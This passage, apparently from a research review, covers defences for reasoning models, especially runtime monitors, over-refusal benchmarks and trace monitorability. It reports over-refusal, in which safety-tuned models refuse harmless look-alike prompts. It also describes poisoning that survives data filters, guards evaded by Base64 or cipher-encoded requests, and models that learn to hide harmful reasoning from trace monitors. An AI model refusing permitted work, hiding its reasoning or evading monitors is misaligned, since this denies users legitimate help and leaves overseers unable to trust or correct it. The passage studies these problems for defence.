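Even the best filter may fail to stop some attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing of every example by another model. It worked even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's text even though the text doesn't mention them. Rewording a dataset in the model's own style, as in the DGR experiments, may therefore protect accuracy without removing a planted behaviour.

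Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing data filters with inspections of a model's internals and audits after training. But an audit can miss planted behaviour if its questions don't cover the affected topic. In *Thought-Transfer*, a model that promoted a fictional textbook in 79 percent of its answers about chemistry study materials never mentioned it in answers on other topics.

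## Tests of runtime monitors and steering during generation

Data filters and retraining do their work before anyone uses a model. A runtime monitor works while the model is writing. It reads the text, or the model's internal activity, and stops the response or sends it back for another attempt when something looks unsafe. The weights stay the same, so a mathematics problem that sets off no alarm gets the same answer as before. If a monitor wrongly stops a share *f* of reasoning problems, and those are neither easier nor harder than the rest, accuracy falls from A to

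$$A' = (1 - f)\,A$$

A model that solves 80 percent of problems would drop to 76 percent if the monitor wrongly stopped one problem in 20. That is a larger loss than most of the careful retraining methods caused, so the false alarm rate matters as much as the share of harm a monitor catches. Monitoring also takes time and computation.

### Guards that read the whole trace

The simplest monitor is a guard model that reads the complete trace together with the user's request. In August 2026, *TRACE* tested 18 guards, most of them trained on prompts and final answers. Their average F1 score was 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on answers and 66.3 on traces, and 14 of the 18 did best on prompts and worst on traces.

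These results support the claim that traces are harder to judge than answers, but they are weak evidence that traces are harder to judge than prompts. F1 rises with the share of unsafe items in a test, and in this benchmark that share was higher for prompts, at 57 percent, than for traces or answers. A rule that labelled every item unsafe would score an F1 of about 73 on prompts, 63 on traces and 62 on answers. The average guard beat that rule by about three points on both prompts and traces, and by eight on answers.

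YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the highest score of any guard model on traces, 84.3, but it scored 88.3 on prompts. If 57 percent of the traces had been unsafe and its error rates had stayed the same, it would have scored 87.1 on traces, cutting the gap from 4.0 points to 1.2.

The guard's error rates are more useful to a developer than its F1 score. It missed 13.65 percent of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77 percent of the safe ones. If one trace in 100 is unsafe in ordinary use, then out of 10,000 traces the guard would catch 86 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 1,560 safe ones, so about 19 in 20 alarms would be false. The real share of false alarms is probably lower, because at least a fifth of the safe traces in the benchmark respond to harmful requests and are unusually hard to judge. A developer would still need to measure the guard's false alarms on ordinary work before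 letting it block traces automatically.

Even the best guards performed poorly on disguised requests. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on traces fell to 38.9 when attackers encoded their requests, for example in Base64 or a simple letter-shifting cipher.

The guards were also bad at locating the harmful content. Where a guard explained its verdict, *TRACE* compared the explanation with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. The highest overlap on traces was 14.9 percent. The figure is probably low partly because a guard that correctly paraphrases a passage shares few words with it.

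Training guards on reasoning traces should help them detect harmful content there. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasoningShield, a guard built for traces that gives each one a single label and a written analysis. The paper reports that ReasoningShield's developers found existing moderation tools lost as much as 20 F1 points on traces. Traces mix safe and unsafe passages, and they often mention a harmful topic without saying anything harmful about it.

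In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also included traces among the 1.19 million training examples for their guards. One version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads finished text and can label it safe, unsafe or controversial. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.0 on the team's own test set of traces and answers, compared with 81.1 for the best earlier guard. The same model scored 75.7 on traces in *TRACE*. The two tests have different questions and probably different shares of unsafe material, but the *TRACE* figure is safer to plan with because it is independent.

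### Labels for single sentences

Kakkar and colleagues labelled 56,931 individual sentences in 1,018 traces from four open-weight models, because a label for a whole trace doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Their 16 labels describe each sentence's role in the reasoning, such as attributing an innocent motive to the user, breaking a harmful task into steps or pointing out a risk. The traces all came from ReasoningShield's training data and were all at least partly harmful.

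Some labels depend on what comes later in the trace. A statement that an activity is illegal counts as a risk warning if the model later refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it helps.

Kakkar and colleagues used the labels to test probes of the models' internal activity. The most basic kind averages the model's activity over sentences with a given label, subtracts the average over other sentences and keeps the difference as a direction v. For a new sentence with activity h, the score for label *b* is

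$$s_b = \frac{h \cdot v_b}{\|v_b\|}$$

and the label with the highest score wins. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to produce h anyway. It does require access to the model's internals, so it is an option for a developer or for anyone running an open-weight model, but not for an outside customer.

When the probes only had to separate harmful sentences from all others, they scored between 0.70 and somewhat over 0.85 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1. With all 16 labels, they scored between 0.25 and 0.50. Language models that read the text did a little better, scoring at most 0.56, and a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the new labels reached 0.64.

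Part of this drop comes from the test itself, since choosing among 16 labels is harder than choosing between two. The best probes had the right label among their top five predictions about 97 percent of the time. The annotator saw the whole trace, but the methods classified each sentence by itself, which gave them little chance of telling a warning from an empty disclaimer.

Although there are many labels, their accuracy is uncertain. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set. The published check compares how often each label occurs in the two groups. The frequencies match closely, but they could match even if many sentences were mislabelled.

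The two-way score is the relevant one for a monitor that only has to stop harmful reasoning, and 0.85 is fairly good. But the data contains no harmless traces, so we cannot tell how often such a probe would interrupt ordinary work.

In 70 percent of the traces that reached harmful instructions, Kakkar and colleagues found neither a safety remark nor an excuse in the five sentences before the instructions began. A monitor that looks for self-jailbreaking, in which the model makes excuses before it complies, might therefore give early warning in some cases but would often give none.

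### Guards that judge text as it appears

Streaming guards check text as the model writes it. They matter most when a user can watch the trace or when an agent may act before it has finished thinking. If the trace stays hidden, a developer can check the whole trace once before releasing the answer.

Qwen3Guard-Stream adds a small classifier to the last layer of a language model to assess safety after every token. Training it required knowing the exact token at which a text becomes unsafe, which people find hard to agree on, so Zhao and colleagues automated the labelling. They cut off an unsafe response after each token and had several models continue it. A token became a candidate if at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Because some models will continue almost anything in a harmful way, another model then checked whether the text up to that point was already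 unsafe. They labelled the first token that passed both tests as the point where the response became unsafe.

On the test set with traces, the streaming guards scored about as well as the versions that read finished text. The 8-billion-parameter streaming guard scored 83.6, against 84.0 for its counterpart, and the 4-billion-parameter one scored slightly higher than its counterpart.

Timing was a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers and in 569 responses that included a trace. In the answers, the guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence about 86 percent of the time. In the responses with a trace, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8 percent of cases, and later or not at all in the rest. If the 128 tokens count from the start of the unsafe passage, as the description of the test suggests, a model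 could write roughly 100 words of it before the alarm, enough for several steps of harmful instructions.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check the text after each sentence instead, on the grounds that a single token carries too little meaning. Their headline result is that SentGuard detects 90.5 percent of unsafe responses within two sentences. That figure averages five test sets, and only one of them, StreamSafe, is designed around responses with a trace. The results for StreamSafe, in percent, were:

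| Guard | Unsafe responses caught within two sentences | Within six sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 89.8 | 99.8 | about 4.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 36.9 | 90.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 52.0 | 95.4 | 45.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 61.5 | 93.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.1 | 88.8 | 7.4 |

(SentGuard's 4.8 percent follows from its average over the five sets and its scores on the other four.)

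SentGuard had an advantage here because Yu and colleagues trained it on StreamSafe's training examples, which include responses cut off partway, with extra examples from around the point where the harm begins. When it was trained on complete responses alone, SentGuard caught only 66.9 percent within two sentences.

StreamSafe's responses are also very short. SentGuard stopped the unsafe ones after 9 percent of the text on average and saved about 164 tokens, which implies that the trace and answer together were about 180 tokens long. Real traces can be a hundred times as long. A guard that needs two sentences in this test may need far more when the harm appears in the middle of a long derivation.

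### How false alarms add up

A guard that checks a trace many times has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless trace of *n* steps is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A false alarm rate of 0.5 percent per step sounds low, but over 200 steps it gives 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The share of harmless traces stopped, in percent, would be:

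| False alarm rate per step | 16 steps | 56 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.7 | 24.5 | 63.3 | 99.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 63.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.5 |

The second column is close to a real case. Responses in Yu and colleagues' timing tests had an average of 16 sentence-like pieces, and SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe responses over the five test sets. These figures imply a false-flag rate of just under 0.5 percent per check. On StreamSafe alone the rate would be about 0.3 percent, and at that rate the monitor would still stop 46 percent of harmless traces with 200 sentences.

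The true figure is lower than 63 percent because errors are not independent. A guard that wrongly flags the word "explosive" may raise ten false alarms in one chemistry trace and none in 50 algebra traces. If the errors clustered perfectly, so that a guard was wrong about every step of a few traces and no step of the others, an error rate of 0.5 percent per step would stop only 0.5 percent of traces. Mathematics problems are also less likely to set off a guard than the sensitive questions in a safety test. I would not use 63 percent as a forecast, but it does show that false alarms can add up over long traces.

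Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 score of 95.3 on StreamSafe when it read each complete response once. When it checked after every sentence, it flagged 45 percent of the safe responses at least once. Chance errors accumulating over repeated checks may explain only part of this. A trace that starts by restating a harmful request looks dangerous until the model declines the request, and a guard that has read only the opening has not yet reached the refusal.

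Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only if it flags two tokens in a row. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of tokens, with each error independent of the others, it would almost certainly stop a harmless trace of 6,000 tokens without this rule. The rule would cut the chance to about 14 percent. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and a guard that is wrong about one tends to be wrong about the other.

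### A second check before blocking

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms by adding a slower check. A small streaming guard classifies every token. When it flags one, a second copy of the guard with a LoRA adapter outlines how the text will probably continue, reasons about the text and its predicted continuation together, and makes its own classification. The system blocks the response only if both copies classify it as unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a streaming guard may stop a passage on preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

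They tested the system on responses by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the results don't show how well it works on traces. The table gives averages in percent over four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts and four kinds of jailbreak:

| Model protected | Harmless prompts refused, one check | Two checks | Attack success rate, one check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
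| GPT-4o | 28.7 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

The second check removed more than half of the refusals and let through hardly any additional attacks. Because it can only cancel alarms, it should never lower the attack success rate, so the tiny drop for DeepSeek-R1 must come from some other variation between the runs.

The check saves time by running while the model keeps generating text. However, the second guard may generate up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, and a user could read the harmful passage in the meantime unless the system holds the text back.

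Wang, Shen and colleagues also changed how they train the first guard, with a relative of gradient projection. They take the gradient g<sub>r</sub> from the reasoning examples, keep only the part that lies along the safety gradient g<sub>s</sub>, and add it to g<sub>s</sub>. But that part is just a multiple of g<sub>s</sub>, so with their settings the sum is

$$g_s + c\,g_s = (1 + c)\,g_s, \qquad c = \frac{g_r \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}$$

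The reasoning examples therefore change only the length of each training step, not its direction. With this training, attack success fell from 8.7 to 6.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 17.1 to 12.5 percent for GPT-4o. The version without it did almost as well as the original guard, so the gain may come from more training on safety examples. Training the guard on the same examples with the plain safety gradient would show whether it does.

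### Delay and computation

How long a user waits depends mainly on whether the model pauses for each check. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses of 160 tokens on average, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing after each of the 16 pieces adds 576 milliseconds. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by checking each finished sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only text that has passed. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write an average piece, which is longer than the check takes, so only the final check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes faster than SentGuard can check, and the delay grows to about 103 milliseconds.

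Pausing for every check would add more than seven seconds to a trace of 200 sentences. Checking in parallel should still add little delay if each check stays fast, but the checks may slow down because the guard has to process a longer text each time.

Guards designed for finished text use a lot of compute when they monitor a trace during generation, because they reread the text at each check. Zhao and colleagues simulated streaming use of Qwen3Guard-Gen by giving it the whole response so far after every 32 tokens. At that interval, a 6,400-token trace would need 200 checks, and the guard would read about 643,000 tokens, roughly 100 times the length of the trace. Qwen3Guard-Stream reads each token once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

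### Going back and trying again

Instead of stopping a response and leaving the user with nothing, a system can delete the unsafe passage and have the model try again. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with a framework called CARE, which holds back the latest 40 tokens. When Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream flags unsafe content, CARE rolls the text back and prompts the model to reflect before continuing, up to five times.

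They also used a Qwen3Guard model as the scorer in reinforcement learning on the same Qwen3-4B. The reward penalised unsafe text in the trace or the answer, penalised refusals less severely, and otherwise depended on how helpful the answer was. This allows a rare comparison of monitoring and retraining on one model. Two judges measured safety on a set made up mostly of jailbreaks. All figures are percentages:

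| Qwen3-4B | Safe (judge: Qwen3-235B) | Safe (judge: WildGuard) | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 43.8 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking on, with rollback | 72.0 | 88.9 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Thinking on, retrained | 83.4 | 97.4 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| Thinking off | 47.5 | 64.7 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Thinking off, with rollback | 85.7 | 95.7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

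Rollback made the thinking model much safer, though not as safe as retraining did. The stricter judge still rated 28 percent of responses unsafe after up to five retries. The two judges differ by 17 points on the same responses, so the size of the improvement is more reliable than the final unsafe rate.

Retraining lowered all three accuracy scores, by 0.9 to 4.7 points. The largest drop, on GPQA, could be due to chance if the test had the usual 198 questions. A monitor should avoid such losses as long as it does not trigger during ordinary reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that response quality, as graded by a language model, rose from 58.1 to 67.8 with rollback, but that score does not measure mathematical or programming ability. Running the monitored model on AIME25 and counting the rollbacks would show directly how the monitor affects reasoning performance.

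Rollback also delayed responses to users by an average of 101 tokens with thinking on and 70 with it off. Longer responses give the guard more chances to intervene.

### Steering the trace

Some methods try to influence a trace from the start. Thinking Intervention inserts safety instructions into the trace, and SafePath adds a short safety opening, which may make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Thought-Aligner replaces risky thoughts with safer ones. ZeroThink makes the model skip its thinking.

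Peng and colleagues' tests with borrowed openings give good reason to expect that the first words of a trace affect the rest of it. An opening can make a trace more harmful as well as safer, so an attacker who can write the opening gains as much as a developer does.

Yong and Bach's rewriting experiment supports the idea of replacing single thoughts, but they rewrote only sentences already known to be excuses. A live system has to find those sentences first with a sentence-level monitor, and whenever the monitor is wrong, the system will miss an excuse or replace a sentence it should have kept.

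Developers can also steer the model's internal activity, as Yong and Bach did to restore refusals. Kakkar and colleagues suggest a separate correction for each kind of harmful behaviour, because the directions for different behaviours are nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence on its own, since two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

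Of these defences, skipping the trace most clearly reduces reasoning performance. It removes the place where harmful reasoning would appear, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests it made DeepSeek-32B almost completely safe on StrongREJECT. Turning thinking off in Qwen3-4B raised its share of safe responses by only 4 to 6 points and lowered its accuracy by 46 points on AIME25, 22 on LiveCodeBench and 14 on GPQA. The safety gains are hard to compare because StrongREJECT's questions are undisguised, while most of those put to Qwen3-4B were jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B also has a built-in switch for thinking, and forcing another model to skip its trace might work differently. Even so, a developer who switched thinking off for every request would lose most of what reasoning training had added.

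Switching thinking off only for suspicious requests would reduce accuracy far less than switching it off for all of them. The loss again depends on the prompt guard's false alarm rate. Qwen3-4B scores 65.6 percent on AIME25 with thinking and 19.1 percent without it. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 percent of mathematics problems, and the model answered those without thinking, its expected score would be 65.1 percent (0.99 × 65.6 + 0.01 × 19.1). At a false alarm rate of 9 percent, roughly that of the best prompt guard in *TRACE*, the score would be 61.4 percent.

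## Over-refusal tests

A model can keep its mathematics score and still become much less useful by refusing harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model did no worse on MATH-500 than before training. However, one version of it refused 47.67 percent of the harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, while the untuned model refused fewer than 5 percent. Sun and colleagues don't say which version their accuracy table describes, but it is probably the one that refused so often, because the safety scores match.

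### Harmless prompts that look harmful

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, along with 200 unsafe prompts of similar structure, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OKTest has 350 harmless prompts. FalseReject has about 16,000 examples, some of which serve as a test.

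Test writers choose these prompts to provoke refusals. A false refusal rate of 35 percent therefore doesn't mean that a model would refuse a third of ordinary requests, but it does allow comparisons between models. Sun and colleagues compared several versions of R1-7B. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each version refused, and its average percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT:

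| Version | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refused | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4.67 | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.00 | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 35.00 | 94.26 |
| R1-ACT | 39 | 35 | 73 | 49.25 | 78.78 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 64.67 | 97.05 |
| SAVeR², no harmless examples | 42 | 36 | 65 | 47.67 | 98.99 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 10 | 18 | 39 | 22.33 | 96.05 |

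(The published average for R1-ACT is 49.25, although its three scores give 49.0.)

Every method that made the model much safer also made it refuse many more harmless requests. SafeChain didn't cause many more of these refusals, but about four in ten of its responses to harmful prompts were still unsafe. R1-ACT did worse than STAR-1 on both safety and over-refusal, perhaps because Sun and colleagues didn't reproduce it well. In their tests, R1-ACT made the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly less safe, which contradicts the results of In and colleagues.

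Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to SAVeR²'s training data cut false refusals by more than half, while unsafe responses rose from about 1 percent to 4 percent. The added examples came from FalseReject, so the model may have done better on that test partly because it had trained on similar prompts. But refusals fell even more on XSTest, which suggests that the improvement extended to other prompts.

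The remaining 22 percent rate is nearly five times that of the untuned model. If the main accuracy table does describe the version without harmless examples, the evidence that SAVeR² preserves reasoning comes from a different model than the evidence that it limits over-refusal.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, independently found a similar rise in over-refusal with the same untuned model. The model refused 1.6 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts without either defence, 36.4 percent with STAR-1, and 41.2 percent with SafePath's short safety opening.

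Both safety-tuned versions gave only safe responses when a prompt stated a harmful request outright. When the model had to infer the harmful aim from scattered information, 18 percent of SafePath's responses and 45 percent of STAR-1's were unsafe. Models that react partly to alarming words, and not only to what the user wants, would be likely to make this combination of errors.

### How refusal spreads to harmless wording

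*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Safety tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate these phrases with refusing too. The paper calls them refusal triggers.

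To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had lost its earlier safety training, using the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where α is the weight on harmful requests paired with refusals. With α = 0.2, the model refused 71 percent of the rewritten requests, compared with 4 percent before tuning. GPT-4o also wrote versions that were progressively less similar to the originals, and the refusal rate fell to 45 percent for the least similar. With α = 1, the model refused 96 percent of even those. That result says little about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything.

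The experiment shows that resemblance to the training requests affects refusals, but not that particular phrases cause them, because the rewritten requests share a topic with the originals as well as wording. The less similar versions may also sound more innocent. Even before the new tuning, a Llama 2 model refused 22 percent of the closest versions and only 3 percent of the least similar.

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with the same mathematics as gradient projection. If a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike have similar gradients, training a model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second. In the three models they tuned, refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together. After tuning, the two larger models refused more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but also more than 20 percent of look-alikes. Gradient similarity stayed high throughout, so ordinary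 safety tuning did little to separate the two kinds of prompt.

This can happen even when the training data includes look-alikes with helpful answers, according to Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Refusals are repetitive, so harmful examples push the weights in a few shared directions. Let g<sub>harm</sub> be their average gradient, and let g<sub>refuse</sub> and g<sub>help</sub> be the gradients for teaching the model to refuse a look-alike or to help with it. A training step of size h on the harmful examples changes the log-odds of refusing the look-alike by about

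$$h\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

With made-up gradients g<sub>harm</sub> = (2, 0), g<sub>refuse</sub> = (1, 1) and g<sub>help</sub> = (−0.5, 1), the dot product g<sub>harm</sub> · (g<sub>refuse</sub> − g<sub>help</sub>) is 3. A step of size 0.1 would raise the log-odds of refusal by 0.3, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients also resembled g<sub>refuse</sub> more than g<sub>help</sub>.

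### Training on matched examples

If harmless wording becomes tied to refusal, a natural remedy is to train the model to answer requests with that wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues paired 248 rewritten requests with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from a public dataset called Alpaca. The Llama 3 results, in percent, were:

| Test | Before tuning | With general examples | With matched examples |
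|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, refused | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Koala (everyday requests), refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (difficult look-alikes), refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| SorryBench, harmful requests answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A model that refuses 95.75 percent of GSM8K can't score above 4.25 percent on it, and a developer looking only at accuracy might conclude that it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. This makes it more plausible that refusals explain part of the large losses after training on DirectRefusal. The study used chat models and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the rates for reasoning models could be quite different.

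Xue, Qi and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they used reinforcement learning with the general examples. The model refused none of the GSM8K problems but 98 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so a mathematics test alone would not have revealed the over-refusal.

Matched examples worked much better than general ones, but the model still refused most of the difficult harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it answered more of the harmful requests. Less closely matched examples cut the share of harmful requests answered to about 4 percent but raised refusals on Koala from 21 percent to 55–60 percent.

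Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety tuning that trains the model to represent harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes differently. Chen, Hao and colleagues train this distinction during safety tuning and also use a form of gradient projection, which removes the part of the look-alikes' gradients that lies along the main harmful directions. Their 500 training examples included 100 look-alikes with helpful answers.

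With this method, Gemma-7B-it answered 87 percent of OKTest's prompts, up from 64 percent, and its share of safe responses on JailbreakBench rose from 90 to 97 percent. MMLU accuracy stayed at 50.6 percent. None of the training examples came from OKTest. Ordinary fine-tuning with look-alikes raised the share of OKTest prompts answered to 75 percent and the share of safe JailbreakBench responses to 96 percent, so much of the gain probably came from the choice of data. All three models in the study were older chat models, and the accuracy tests were multiple-choice, so the results don't show that the method preserves long reasoning.

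### How combined scores rank methods

Papers often combine safety and helpfulness into one number. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean

$$H = \frac{2us}{u+s}$$

where u is the percentage of harmless prompts answered and s is the percentage of safe responses to harmful ones. STAR-1 has u = 65.00 and s = 94.26, so H is 76.9. SafeChain has u = 98.00 and s = 59.32, so H is 73.9. STAR-1 ranks higher, but only because the formula gives both percentages equal weight. With a weight w on answering harmless prompts, the formula becomes

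$$H_w = \frac{1}{w/u + (1-w)/s}$$

At w = 0.6, STAR-1 scores 74.2 and SafeChain 77.7. The order changes at a weight of about 0.55.

The right weight depends on who uses the model and how bad each error is. If a service receives 20 harmless requests that look harmful and 10 harmful ones a day, then at the rates in the table, STAR-1 would wrongly refuse about 7 requests and give 0.6 unsafe responses. SafeChain would wrongly refuse 0.4 and give 4.1 unsafe responses. STAR-1 is the better choice if one unsafe response is worse than about two needless refusals. The operators of a medical information service and a public chatbot for teenagers could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

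The choice of which measures to combine affects the result even more. When Sun and colleagues combine safety with general accuracy, SAVeR² raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 52.7 to 76.3. When they combine safety with over-refusal, the version trained without harmless examples scores 68.4, barely above the untuned model's 67.0. The matching safety scores suggest that this version is the same model as the one that scored 76.3. If so, almost all of its apparent advantage disappears once over-refusal is counted.

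The combined score that Xue, Qi and colleagues use has a different flaw, because models that fail in opposite ways can score almost the same. It adds the average refusal rate on harmless prompts to the average attack success rate, although they describe it as a mean. Their untuned Llama 3 model answered 83 percent of harmful requests and refused 7 percent of harmless ones, for a score of 89.95. After tuning with general examples, it answered fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests but refused 90 percent of harmless ones, for a score of 90.04.

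### Lost ability or a misplaced threshold

A model may refuse a harmless request because it can no longer tell it from a harmful one, or because it now refuses at a lower level of suspicion. A lower threshold increases refusals of both kinds of request without changing how well the model separates them. Psychologists measure this separation with

$$d' = z(\text{harmful refused}) - z(\text{harmless refused})$$

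where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Treating every safe response in Sun and colleagues' table as a refusal gives a d′ of 1.7 for the untuned model, 2.0 for STAR-1, 1.5 for RealSafe-R1 and 2.4 for SAVeR² without harmless examples. Adding those examples raises it only to 2.5.

By this rough calculation, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 mostly lowered the threshold, while SAVeR² also improved the separation. The harmless examples then mostly moved SAVeR²'s threshold back. The figures depend on the bell-curve assumption and the choice of test prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

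Models differ in more than their refusal thresholds. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe responses to harmful prompts. If only the threshold varied, models that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer unsafe responses. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1 percent of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.3 percent of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, with 0.8 and 0.2 percent, and Airavata-7B did worse on both, with 40.7 and 11.7 percent. These models differ in many ways besides safety tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

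A direct test would measure the probability of refusal for every prompt before and after safety tuning, then compare the two versions at the same false refusal rate. If the tuned R1-7B were as safe as the untuned model when both refused 4.67 percent of harmless prompts, tuning would have changed only the threshold for refusal. If it were less safe, tuning would have made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

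Neither result would show whether the model can still do the tasks it refuses. To find out, researchers would have to bypass the refusal, for instance by writing the first words of the answer, and then grade what the model writes next. The programming test that Xue and Mirzasoleiman modified did this by accident, and the fully fine-tuned models had kept some of their ability. Over-refusal therefore looks more like a badly set refusal threshold than a loss of reasoning ability, although a good threshold is harder to find when the model separates harmful and harmless requests poorly.

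## What developers report about deployed models

The studies so far mostly tested open-weight models. Most public information about the reasoning traces of hosted models comes from the companies that run them.

OpenAI now advises against scoring traces in reinforcement learning. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for building an evidence-based argument that a training run is safe. One guideline, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. The drawback, as with RECAP, is that the reward then does not discourage harmful text in a trace. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so its own training may not yet follow every guideline. The guidelines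 also cover only reinforcement learning, so developers can still fine-tune a model on example traces written to be safe.

### Unfiltered traces in gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of either open-weight model, so that developers could monitor the traces and researchers could study them. As a result, the traces can contain invented material and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so the company advises developers not to show them to users unfiltered.

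According to the same card, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse unsafe prompts. In this method, a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Safety training therefore probably influenced the traces indirectly, even without a penalty for harmful content in them.

On known jailbreaks, graders judged between 97.9 and 99.3 percent of the larger model's responses acceptable, depending on the topic. On harder conversations modelled on real use, the figure ranged from 69.2 percent for non-violent illicit requests to 96.7 percent for sexual content involving minors. A model can thus resist known jailbreaks well without direct pressure on its traces. The tables don't report results for traces separately, so they don't show how much harmful text a developer would have to filter out.

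gpt-oss can call tools from within its trace. OpenAI describes the raw trace as crucial for tool use and tells developers to keep giving the model its earlier reasoning until it has written a final answer. Developers should therefore filter only the copy that users see, because deleting passages from the model's copy could disrupt the task. They could also expose the raw trace by accident, because the convention OpenAI recommends for one common programming interface returns the trace with every answer unless the request excludes it.

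### The dispute over training traces

The case for training models to write safe traces is strongest for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can show users a summary instead of the trace, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. After that, only training that has made the traces safer still protects the people who read them. SAVeR², for example, attempts this by rewarding traces without usable detail.

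Such training would mostly prevent accidental exposure. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that malicious users can fine-tune an open-weight model. OpenAI made its own test version by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe prompts, and found this approach highly effective. Similar fine-tuning would probably undo safety training on traces as well.

The opposing view is that developers should leave raw traces alone, hide them from users and have monitors read them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading traces can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere called the opportunity to monitor traces "fragile" in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI found that models penalised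 for "bad thoughts" in their traces could learn to hide those thoughts and still misbehave.

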